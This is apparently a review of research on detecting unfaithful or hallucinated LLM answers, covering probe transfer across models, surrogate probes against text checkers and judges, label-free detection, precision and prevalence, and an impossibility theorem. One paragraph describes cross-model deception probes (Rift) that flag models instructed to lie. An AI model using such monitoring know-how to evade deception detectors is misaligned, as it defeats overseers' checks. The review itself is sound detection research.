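In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested moving a detector between models without a map. They chose Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose hidden states have the same length, so a detector fitted to one could run on the others unchanged. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, conversation, mathematics, coding and tool use, and used one fifth of the data for training and the rest for testing.

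They trained three established detectors that classify hidden states (MM, SEP and SAPLMA). Each did well on the model it was trained on but fell close to chance on the other two. In a related test on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on raw hidden states scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on the new model.

Each model in these tests answered the questions itself, so moving a detector to another model changed both the author and the reader. The new reader is the likelier cause of the collapse, because changing the author alone lowered the AUROC of Obeso and colleagues' detectors by a few hundredths. When Deng and colleagues instead kept the model and moved ordinary trained detectors to a new benchmark, the averages were 0.637 to 0.680, well above chance. They regard this as evidence, but not proof, that mismatched hidden states caused the collapse, because the training data also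 differed.

### Relations between hidden states

CHORD tries to avoid the problem by using relations between hidden states. For two tokens t and t′ in the same layer, the simplest version computes

R(t, t′) = exp(−|t − t′| / τ) · ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖

The first factor gives less weight to pairs of tokens that are far apart in the text, at a rate set by τ. The second is the distance between the two states, which doesn't change when the axes are swapped, as in the toy example. Deng and colleagues also compared layers with one another, and blocks of numbers within the hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs when they trained a classifier on one model and tested it on another.

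| Input | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.69–0.73 |
| Perplexity, without training | about 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, without training | about 0.75 |

Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. It still beat the relations, which used a fixed formula at this stage.

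The toy example explains only part of the improvement. The relations determine how much weight each hidden state gets in an average, but the average is still in the model's own coordinates. Cutting the states into blocks also breaks the invariance, because a rotation that mixes the blocks changes the distances between them. As the paper describes the test, the classifier is trained on one model's answers to a set of questions and then scores the other model's answers to the same questions. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, some of the improvement may come from the classifier recognising the question.

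The full method learns how to weight the relations. It treats each combination of layer, token and block as a node in a network, and an attention mechanism passes information between nodes based on their positions and the similarity of their contents. Training repeatedly holds out one model, updates the detector on the others, and favours updates that also improve detection on the held-out model.

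Deng and colleagues trained CHORD on two model families and tested it on a third, rotating through Llama, Qwen and Ministral. Over eight models and seven benchmarks, it averaged 0.804, against 0.715 for the best method that needs no training and at most 0.518 for ordinary trained detectors. It came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. CHORD needed both the learned relations and the practice on held-out models to lead clearly. Its average fell to 0.708 without the learned relations and to 0.727 without the practice, both close to the 0.715 of the best untrained method.

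This is the strongest evidence that a detector based on hidden states can move to an unfamiliar model, but most of the labels record whether an answer was correct, not whether a source supported it. CHORD also took its hidden states from the model that wrote each answer, whereas a surrogate processes text that another model wrote. Deng and colleagues say their experiments do not cover changing the model and the task at the same time.

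Deception probes show that the transfer can succeed with a much simpler classifier. *Rift* (2026) replaces raw activations with relative codes, which usually describe a state by its similarity to the same model's states on a set of reference texts. These similarities, like distances, stay the same when the axes are swapped. A logistic regression trained on one model family and tested on another reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.98 across six pairings. The models were told to lie, for instance in a role play, and lying on instruction may leave a much clearer trace than an honest mistake about a museum's hours.

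### Attention ratios from a 7B to a 13B model

An early attempt to move a detector of source faithfulness used attention. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, computed one number per attention head, the lookback ratio:

LR = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context is the head's average attention weight per token of the source, and A_new is its average per token of the answer so far. Suppose the museum notice has 60 tokens, the answer has 10 so far, and 60% of a head's attention falls on the notice and 40% on the answer. The averages are 0.01 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. A logistic regression takes the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of the answer, and predicts whether that stretch is faithful.

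LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and LLaMA-2-13B has 1,600, with no obvious correspondence between them. Chuang and colleagues therefore ran the 13B model over text that the 7B model had written, and fitted a linear regression to reconstruct the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's, so that the 7B classifier could use them. The paper describes this as transfer without retraining. The classifier was not retrained, but the regression had to be fitted. Because both models processed the same text, this test comes closest to changing only the model that reads the text.

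The table gives the AUROC on the 13B model for stretches whose boundaries the annotations had already marked.

| Training task → test task | Classifier trained on 13B | Classifier moved from 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Questions → new questions | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The moved classifier is clearly useful, but it scores 0.06 to 0.13 lower, a larger drop than the paper's "slightly worse" suggests, even though the two models belong to the same family. In practice, a checker would not know where the errors begin and end. On fixed chunks of eight tokens, which don't require knowing this, the moved classifier was at most 0.016 behind, but only because both classifiers were weak, scoring 0.588 to 0.637.

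Chuang and colleagues argue that attention weights mean more when a model wrote the text itself than under teacher forcing, but their results give little support for this claim. In the two tests that changed the task, the 7B model scored 0.853 and 0.820 on its own text, while the 13B model scored 0.840 and 0.843 on the 7B model's text.

### Ignoring the numbering of attention heads

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows that heads at the same position in two models can behave very differently. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but for one hallucinated token, the correlation between their lookback ratios at matching positions was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest ratio in Llama and a ratio near zero in Mistral.

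The numbering of heads is arbitrary for a mathematical reason. The output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads,

Σₕ Aₕ Vₕ Wₕ

where Aₕ holds the attention weights of head h, Vₕ the vectors they combine, and Wₕ the part of the output matrix that belongs to that head. Reordering the terms changes nothing in the output, so two models can perform the same computation with their heads in a different order.

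LEMON is a neural network whose score stays the same when the heads within a layer are reordered. It treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as the links between them, and also uses the probability of each answer token. It also tolerates a shift in layer numbering, though this symmetry is only approximate because the order of layers matters.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The data came from RAGTruth, so the labels concern faithfulness to the source. Qwen2.5-32B supplied the labels for models that RAGTruth does not cover. The detectors scored individual tokens, which is harder than scoring whole answers.

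| Detector | Mean AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback Lens, unaligned | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens, heads aligned first | 0.571 |
| LEMON, sensitive to the order of heads | 0.587 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON, without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON, complete | 0.694 |

Ignoring the order of heads accounts for most of the gain, about 0.11. The same kind of network reached 0.645 with token probabilities alone, so attention is less essential than the paper's emphasis suggests. The complete detector is still far from reliable, but it needs no labels from the new model, and a few labelled examples improved it further. LEMON, like CHORD, used the internals of the model that wrote the text, so its tests changed both the model that wrote the text and the model that read it at the same time.

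### Token identities as shared coordinates

A detector can also avoid model-specific axes by using words. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces GURI, which uses the ten most probable tokens at each position. Earlier detectors of this kind kept only the probabilities, so they could not distinguish a model split evenly between "4.15" and "4.30", which state different times, from one split between "4.15" and "quarter past", which differ only in wording.

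GURI splits each candidate's text with the same tokenizer, whichever model produced it, and gives each token a fixed random vector. The averaged vector for "4.30" is therefore the same for every model, so no alignment is needed.

Goldshtein and colleagues moved detectors between Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on three question sets. GURI beat LOS-Net, a detector that uses only probabilities, in 17 of 18 transfers, by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 depending on the question set. In five cases it even beat a LOS-Net trained on the new model.

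This did not hold when the task changed. In transfers to or from the one dataset that supplied a passage with each question, GURI averaged 0.529 when the model stayed the same and 0.510 when the model changed too. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, even inside another word.

GURI uses the generator's probabilities, and it improved on LOS-Net for GPT-4.1, which returns them. For a closed model that returns only text, a checker could give GURI a surrogate's probabilities instead, since every open model provides the same kind of probability list. The experiments did not include this.

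### Refitting after a change of surrogate

A museum service that replaces its surrogate normally has to fit the detector again. The task labels remain valid, so the service runs the new surrogate over its stored questions, notices and answers, chooses a layer, trains a new classifier and sets a new threshold.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that extracting the hidden states takes under an hour per model on one A100 graphics card. An unfamiliar architecture also requires a one-time search for the best layer. Each probe is tied to the numerical precision of its surrogate, so switching to a compressed copy of the same surrogate is a reason to refit the probe. The paper did not test whether a probe works on a different surrogate, but predicts that it would not.

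Transferable detectors are more useful to a service that no longer has its labelled texts, perhaps because it had to delete visitors' questions. The service could fit a map between the old and new surrogates on unlabelled text, as Chuang and colleagues did, but it would need new labels to measure how much accuracy the detector lost in the move.

A new closed model usually does not need a new classifier, but the service should still label a small sample of the model's answers to check that the old threshold works.

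## What internal signals add to reading the text itself

A museum service can check an answer without using a surrogate's hidden states or attention. It can ask a language model, called a prompted judge, whether the notice supports the answer. It can also run a text checker, such as MiniCheck or LettuceDetect, which is a model trained on labelled examples to compare a text with its source and return a verdict. Either approach might catch the wrong "4.30 pm".

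A surrogate's internals cannot contain information about the answer that the text lacks. The surrogate computes every hidden state from the question, the notice and the answer, so anyone with those texts and its weights can reproduce the states. The generator's own internals, by contrast, can also reflect hidden instructions from the provider. A surrogate contributes only computation. For example, it may already have related "quarter after four" to "4.15", and a small classifier can then use the result. The practical question is whether this works better than having a model produce a verdict directly.

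### Measuring the gain

A probe's own AUROC does not answer that question. Suppose a text checker and a probe each score 0.85. If they rank the same answers in the same order, combining them adds nothing. If the probe catches contradictions that the checker misses, the combination could score well above 0.85, and even a weaker probe might be worth adding. The right test is to build the best detector possible without internals, add the internals, and compare the two on the same examples:

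Gain = AUROC(text and output signals + internals) − AUROC(text and output signals)

The result means little if the baseline is weak. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined benchmarks that supply a correct and a false answer to each question. On HaluEval, a simple measure of shared wording with the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 without running a language model. The paper's own hidden-state probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the same data but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The museum service has no reference answer, so it could not use the wording measure. But these scores show that internal signals can score highly by picking up differences in wording that a much simpler method would also find.

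Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran the incremental test directly on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, a model had to give the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique passed. The second consisted of multiple-choice questions.

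The baseline combined five groups of signals:

- the identifiers or the option letter that the model gave
- surface features such as length and format
- the words of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence on the identifier task
- the words of the prompt

A classifier scored each group, and a second classifier combined the scores. A sixth score, based on the hidden states, was then added. The table gives the AUROCs. The baseline includes the full response for both tasks.

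| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A different way of extracting the hidden states raised Qwen's gain on identifiers to 0.004, so the paper summarises the gains as about 0.004 on identifiers and 0.039 on multiple choice. The hidden states alone performed much better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they added far less to reading the text on identifiers.

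Much of that contrast arises because there was little room for improvement with Qwen, where the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. That score is probably so high because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. Each of the four gains in the table is 14% to 17% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

The apparent gain from hidden states depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token probabilities, sampling and confidence signals, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the apparent gain rose to 0.257, even though the combined detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A paper that compared its probe only with the weaker baseline could have reported a much larger improvement.

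This experiment differs from a surrogate check because the hidden states came from the model that wrote the answers, and neither task supplied a source document. The baseline was broad, but it represented text by the frequency of words and short character strings, which cannot show whether two sentences agree. It included neither a prompted judge nor a trained text checker. The gains of 0.004 and 0.039 therefore measure what the generator's hidden states add to output statistics, and those states might add less to a good judge.

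Access to internals does not guarantee better detection either. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under a single procedure. On RAGTruth, the average AUROC over four models was 0.61 for text-only methods, 0.64 for methods with token probabilities, and 0.63 for methods with internals. Some methods with internals did much better than that average. One was the hidden-state classifier SAPLMA:

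| Generator | Best text-only method | Best method with token probabilities | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.713 | 0.730 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.700 | 0.747 | 0.764 |

SAPLMA scored best in every comparison, but it had labelled training examples and the methods in the other two columns did not. The labels also came from a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, so the test counted that judge's errors as correct. *OpenHalDet* therefore cannot show whether internal signals work better than a judge.

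### A surrogate and a text checker on the same answers

*Grounding Probes* comes closest to the test the museum service needs because it uses true surrogates, human labels and a text checker trained on the same data. The method averages the surrogate's hidden states for the answer tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers, and fits a logistic regression on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers. The table gives the AUROC on the 2,700 test answers.

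| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect-large, 396 million parameters | 0.864 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect-large and the 3B probe | 0.915 |
| LettuceDetect-large and the 14B probe | 0.924 |

MiniCheck is a weak baseline on this data, where answer length alone scores slightly higher (0.664). LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on RAGTruth. The 14B probe beats LettuceDetect by 0.030. Averaging the two detectors' scores beats LettuceDetect alone by 0.060 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070), so they evidently make different mistakes. LettuceDetect scores slightly higher than the probe on descriptions of structured data (0.897 against 0.880), where matching words is a good clue, but much lower on summaries (0.746 against 0.838).

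The gain was largest for the two closed generators, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These results come from answers the models actually wrote, whereas Singh and colleagues used artificial groups.

| Generator | Unfaithful answers | LettuceDetect-large | 14B probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
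| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |

Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 answers were unfaithful, so the estimated improvement from 0.767 to 0.872 is imprecise. The training data also contained answers from all six generators. When the researchers left one generator out of training, the probe's AUROC barely changed on average, and they put the possible drop at about 0.02.

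The 0.060 gain shows that a probe on a surrogate is useful as a second detector, but not that the second detector has to use hidden states. The gain could also come from averaging two different detectors, which often helps, or from the much larger language model that the probe brought in. To isolate the value of the hidden states, one would train the same surrogate to state a verdict, average that verdict with LettuceDetect's score, and check whether averaging with the probe still does better.

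Published results suggest that a language model trained to detect hallucinations from the text alone would be a serious competitor to probes. RAG-HAT, one such model, has a reported F1 of 0.839 on RAGTruth, and a newer text-only detector with 2 billion parameters has 0.818. The best combination in *Grounding Probes* scores 0.820, and the paper does not claim to beat either detector. The 14B probe alone ranks answers better than LettuceDetect, but its F1 at the default threshold is only 0.763, below LettuceDetect's 0.792.

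*PARALLAX* contradicts these results on the same benchmark. It reports that all 22 of its methods, including trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its own table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. But it tested on only about 100 answers, a fifth of its 500 examples, so a useless detector could score anywhere from roughly 0.38 to 0.62 by chance. DRIFT had 49,164 inputs and only 400 training examples. In *Grounding Probes*, probes on the uncompressed states memorised even 15,090 examples unless the researchers limited them more strictly. The failure is therefore more likely due to a lack of data than a lack of signal, as the success of SAPLMA in *OpenHalDet* also suggests.

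### Where the text checker wins

The ranking reverses on LLM-AggreFact. Singh and colleagues ran their eighteen-signal detectors on 12,948 of its examples, and balanced accuracy ranged from 67.1% with LLaMA-3-3B as the surrogate to 69.9% with Gemma-2-9B. They report 75.0% for MiniCheck-FT5, which is 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points higher than the detectors.

The detectors did worse despite help from text checking, since the HHEM score was one of their inputs and their training data included 7,076 synthetic examples from the MiniCheck project. The gap may be slightly different if the figure for MiniCheck comes from the full collection rather than the examples left after Singh and colleagues removed overlaps with their training data, but it is unlikely to disappear.

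Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the move from the shortened sources used in training to the longer ones in LLM-AggreFact. Two signals, the size of the MLP output and the word overlap between answer and source, reversed direction for every surrogate. Their explanation is plausible because overlap can fall when a longer source contains more words that the answer does not use, but the reversal does not show that length caused the lower accuracy.

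They predict that training on 2,000 characters of each source instead of 1,200, and adding two more datasets, would reduce the gap to between one and three points. They had not run this experiment, and because it would add datasets as well as length, a smaller gap would not show that length was the cause. A cleaner test would compare the detectors with MiniCheck only on sources shorter than 1,200 characters. If the gap remained, length could not be the main explanation.

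MiniCheck beats these surrogate-based detectors on LLM-AggreFact, but the probes beat MiniCheck by more than 0.2 in AUROC on RAGTruth. In both comparisons, the detector trained on RAGTruth did well on RAGTruth and the other did well elsewhere. The museum service would therefore learn more from a few hundred of its own labelled answers than from either result.

### Prompted judges

Prompting a surrogate to judge an answer can work much worse than fitting a probe to its hidden states. *Grounding Probes* asked each of its four surrogates whether any part of the answer lacked support in the context, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs from 0.418 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.728 with Qwen2.5-14B. Probes on the same models gave AUROCs from 0.879 to 0.894, and both methods needed only one pass over the text.

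The paper concludes that the hidden state carries information that the verdict does not. This may be true, but the probe was also trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the judge had a single untuned prompt and no examples. The Qwen2.5-3B judge almost never favoured "Yes", and Llama's score below 0.5 suggests that the prompt did not suit it. The paper treats the judges' scores as a lower bound. Part of the gap therefore comes from training, and part may disappear with a better prompt.

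Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, compared internals with a stronger judge, GPT-4o. This was not a surrogate test, since their method uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer. It averages the hidden states of the eight most distinctive answer tokens into a vector a. A separate small model turns the retrieved passages into a vector, and a linear map fitted on 200 examples converts it into a vector d of the same length as a. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the two:

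D = √( (a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d) )

Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors normally vary little. If D exceeds a threshold, the method flags the answer.

On medical questions with Llama-3-8B as the generator, this rule had an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.948 for GPT-4o. The gap was 0.007 with Qwen-2.5-7B as the generator and 0.015 with Mistral-7B. The rule added 0.77 milliseconds per answer, while GPT-4o took about 5.3 seconds.

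There is good reason to be cautious about how close that result is, because Yu and colleagues created unfaithful cases by replacing the context with contradictory evidence, which can be easier to detect than a model's natural errors. In a harder test on questions that require two documents, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the context only partly supported the answer.

The figures for the judge, GPT-4o, are also inconsistent. According to the paper, GPT-4o returned only "SUPPORTED" or "UNSUPPORTED". The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its balanced accuracy, so with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful answers, the reported AUROC of 0.948 implies an F1 of at least 0.945, but the paper reports 0.881. Either GPT-4o also returned a graded score that the paper does not describe, or one of the two figures is wrong.

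Yu and colleagues suggest using a smaller open model as a surrogate for closed generators, but did not test this. A surrogate would lose most of the speed advantage because it would first have to process the whole text. The 0.77 milliseconds cover only the extra calculation, which uses hidden states that the generator has already computed while writing.

None of these studies used a judge stronger than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Today's leading models are considerably more capable and would probably make better judges, leaving less room for a small surrogate to improve on them. How much less is unknown and can't be inferred from the GPT-4o results.

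### Cost, privacy and speed

The reported times put the methods in a clear order, although they come from different machines and datasets.

| Check | Time per answer |
|---|---|
| *LatentAudit*, on the generator's own activations | 0.77 ms extra |
| LettuceDetect-large | 81 ms |
| Probe on a surrogate with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 60–198 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | about 5,300 ms |
| Repeated sampling with ten extra answers | about 28,500 ms |

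A visitor waiting at her phone would barely notice the difference between 80 and 200 milliseconds, but five more seconds would annoy her. A surrogate is therefore much faster than a remote judge but has no real speed advantage over a trained text checker. Running both the checker and the surrogate, one after the other, would take longer than either alone, about 280 milliseconds for LettuceDetect-large and the 14B probe.

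Yu and colleagues estimate that checking an answer costs $0.15 with GPT-4o and $0.0006 with their own method. Checking 5,000 answers a day would then cost $750 with GPT-4o and $3 with their method. The GPT-4o estimate seems high for a short question and one medical abstract, so the real saving may be much smaller, but it would still matter to a service that checks every answer.

Privacy is a weak reason to choose a surrogate over a text checker, since both can run locally. A local check protects privacy when the alternative is to send data, such as a patient's record, to a judge run by another company. But if the judge comes from the same provider as the closed model, using it reveals almost nothing new, because the service has already sent that provider the question and the source.

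A service could also run a fast check on every answer and send only doubtful cases to a slower one. *Grounding Probes* tested a version of this in which LettuceDetect scored every answer and the probe's score replaced LettuceDetect's when LettuceDetect was uncertain. AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect alone, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 because no single threshold suited the mix of two kinds of score. Averaging both scores for every answer worked better. A museum service that passes doubtful answers to a strong judge can avoid this problem by treating the judge's verdict as final and setting a separate threshold for answers that only the fast check scored.

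## What can be checked without task labels

Trained probes outperform prompted judges partly because they learn from labelled examples. A museum service that has just opened has notices and answers but no labels, because nobody has compared the answers with the notices. With labels, the service could work out which direction of a score means "unfaithful", where to put the threshold, which features matter, and how often the detector is wrong.

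A fixed formula such as cross-model perplexity needs no labels to choose its features, but using it means assuming whether a higher score indicates more or less faithfulness. The formula gives the service no way to test that assumption, and it provides no threshold or error rate.

### Direction and features

The assumed direction of a score can be wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of six detection methods, tested answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods gave slightly higher suspicion scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. One of the three measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, but these small models tended to repeat the same misconception when they were wrong and to phrase correct answers in varied ways.

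*HalluScan* reversed these three scores before reporting its results, which a checker without labels could not have done. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026), which compares detectors of a different kind, calls reversing a score after seeing the test labels "an oracle operation" and keeps reversed scores out of its main comparison. By that standard, the corrected results in *HalluScan* depend on labels.

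A few labels can be enough to tell whether a higher score means a more or less faithful answer, but only if the score is strong. Suppose the service labels five pairs of answers, each with one faithful and one unfaithful answer, and chooses the direction that ranks most of the pairs correctly. This choice is right about 94% of the time if the score's AUROC is 0.8, but only 59% of the time if it is 0.55.

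Features are harder to choose without labels, because so many can be computed from hidden states and attention. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several label-free formulas, including the Hidden Score and Attention Score from LLM-Check. On the most severe factual errors, the Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics, while the Attention Score did best in history (0.75) and counting (0.65). For some other kinds of fault, AUROCs fell far below chance. A checker therefore still needs labels to choose among the formulas.

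Some methods search for the right feature without labels. One of them, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks in a model's hidden states for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as a direction representing truth would. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, cite evidence that this condition is too weak and that CCS can instead identify sentences that contain a negation. The condition also holds with the signs reversed, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

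*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) found that CCS and MIND, another unsupervised detector, mostly did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true. The paper's own method, IRIS, had the highest average accuracy of the unsupervised methods on all three collections, leading by 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2%. Label-free detection can therefore improve, but many researchers still prefer labels. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) trains probes, citing the limited accuracy of training-free methods.

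### The same detector at two error rates

Without labels, the service can still choose a threshold that flags the 10% of answers with the highest scores. This controls the staff's workload, but it does not show how many of the flags are right.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers if 50 or 300 are unfaithful.

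| | 50 unfaithful | 300 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 77% |
| Unfaithful answers missed | 10 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are unfaithful | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first, staff who check the flagged answers will find that most are fine, and may soon stop checking. The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision:

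precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of all answers that are unfaithful, TPR is the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of faithful answers that it flags.

A single generator's error rate can differ this much between tasks. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, annotators of RAGTruth found unsupported content in 4% of GPT-4's answers to questions, 8% of its summaries and 28% of its descriptions of structured data. If the detector in the example checked these outputs, 26% of its flags on the answers and 76% of its flags on the descriptions would be correct.

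*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect with one detector on three datasets named after US economic announcements. In the first, every item was a genuine case, so every flag was necessarily correct. In the second, 82% of items were genuine cases and 91% of flags were correct. In the third, 10.5% of items were genuine cases and 18.3% of flags were correct, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted. Averaging the precision on the first two datasets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third.

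The service cannot calculate precision from the number of flags alone. In the first column of the table, the detector flags 135 answers. It would also flag 135 if 100 answers were unfaithful and it caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Precision would then be 67% instead of 30%. If the service knew TPR and FPR, it could calculate the error rate from the number of flags, as (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. But it needs labels to measure TPR and FPR, and both rates may change with the task.

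Staff can measure precision fairly easily by checking all 135 flagged answers. Finding missed errors takes much more work, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are unfaithful. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers has about a 30% chance of containing none of them.

### Learning from correct examples alone

The museum service may have plenty of correct text, such as replies written by experienced staff, but no labelled errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in most cases, a detector cannot learn from correct examples alone.

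In their formal setting, each possible world has a language, which is the set of statements that would be true in that world. The possible languages are L₁, L₂, and so on, and one of them, K, is the language of the real world. G is the set of statements that the model under test can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

The detector starts with the list but no information about which language is K. At each step it receives one more true statement. It can then check whether the model would produce each of finitely many statements, and it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It gets no feedback on its guesses. The detector succeeds if, for any K and G and any order of the true statements, all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

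An imaginary museum with infinitely many numbered rooms shows why detecting hallucinations from true statements alone can be impossible. Either all the rooms are open or only finitely many are. The model under test outputs "Room n is open" for every n, so it hallucinates unless all the rooms are open. The detector receives only true statements about open rooms.

Suppose the first statement is "Room 1 is open", repeated. Room 1 might be the only open room, so a successful detector must eventually output "hallucinates". As soon as it does, the repeated statement changes to "Room 2 is open". Rooms 1 and 2 might now be the only open ones, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates" again, and then the statement changes to "Room 3 is open". Continued forever, this sequence mentions every room, so it is valid for the museum in which all rooms are open and the model is always right. The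 detector still outputs "hallucinates" infinitely often, so no detector can succeed in every case.

This adapts Mark Gold's 1967 argument about learning a language from examples. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls the obstacle one-sidedness, meaning that the learner keeps seeing correct examples but is never corrected. True statements can rule out a language that omits one of them, but not a language that contains all of them and some false statements.

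Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of languages exactly when a learner could identify K from correct examples. One half of the proof is simple, because someone who can identify K can go through the possible statements one by one and look for any that the model produces but K does not contain.

The other half turns a detector into a way of identifying K. At each step, the learner keeps the languages that contain all the examples so far and runs the detector on each one as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually eliminate every language that omits any true statement, and the detector eliminates those that contain false ones. The learner chooses the first language on the list that passes both tests.

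In 1980 Dana Angluin showed when identification is possible. Every language on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller language on the list also contains. In the museum example, the language in which all rooms are open has no tell-tale, because any finite set of rooms might be the only ones open. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), identification is impossible even for the regular languages, a simple class in computer science.

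(The paper by Karbasi and colleagues illustrates its result with a list that does not fit. Its languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and the paper states that no detector exists for them. But the smallest number in the multiples of i is i itself, so a learner can identify K by guessing the smallest number received so far. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

Labelled errors change the result, because they make detection possible for every countable list of languages. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement in some order, each labelled true or false. Whenever a false one arrives, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. A single false statement that the model would produce proves that it hallucinates. If the model does hallucinate, one of its false statements must eventually arrive. If it does not, the detector never finds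 one.

### What the theorem does not cover

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their setting is easier than detection in practice, because the examples contain no mistakes and the detector has unlimited computing power, so an impossibility result should apply in practice too. But in other ways their setting is harder than checking a museum's answers.

The theorem is about whether a model ever produces a false statement, but the service has to check a single answer. For a single statement, a trivial rule is eventually right whatever K is, and it needs no labelled errors. It outputs "false" until the statement arrives among the true ones, and "true" afterwards. The rule is useless to a visitor, because nobody can know whether a missing statement is false or has not arrived yet. A guarantee that holds only after some unknown number of steps is therefore little evidence that a detector works today.

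The main difficulty disappears when a source is available. The theorem depends on K being unknown, but for source faithfulness the standard is the notice, so the service does not have to infer the time of last admission from examples. It needs a checker that can compare the answer with the notice, which is a problem of understanding language.

A surrogate brings prior knowledge to this problem. Its training text includes corrections, denials and sentences such as "closed on Mondays", so it contains evidence of what is false as well as what is true. Many open models have also learned from people's ratings of good and bad answers. The theorem allows for such help, since its claim is that detection is typically impossible "without additional assumptions or signals". It also requires success in every possible case, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can be useful without meeting that standard.

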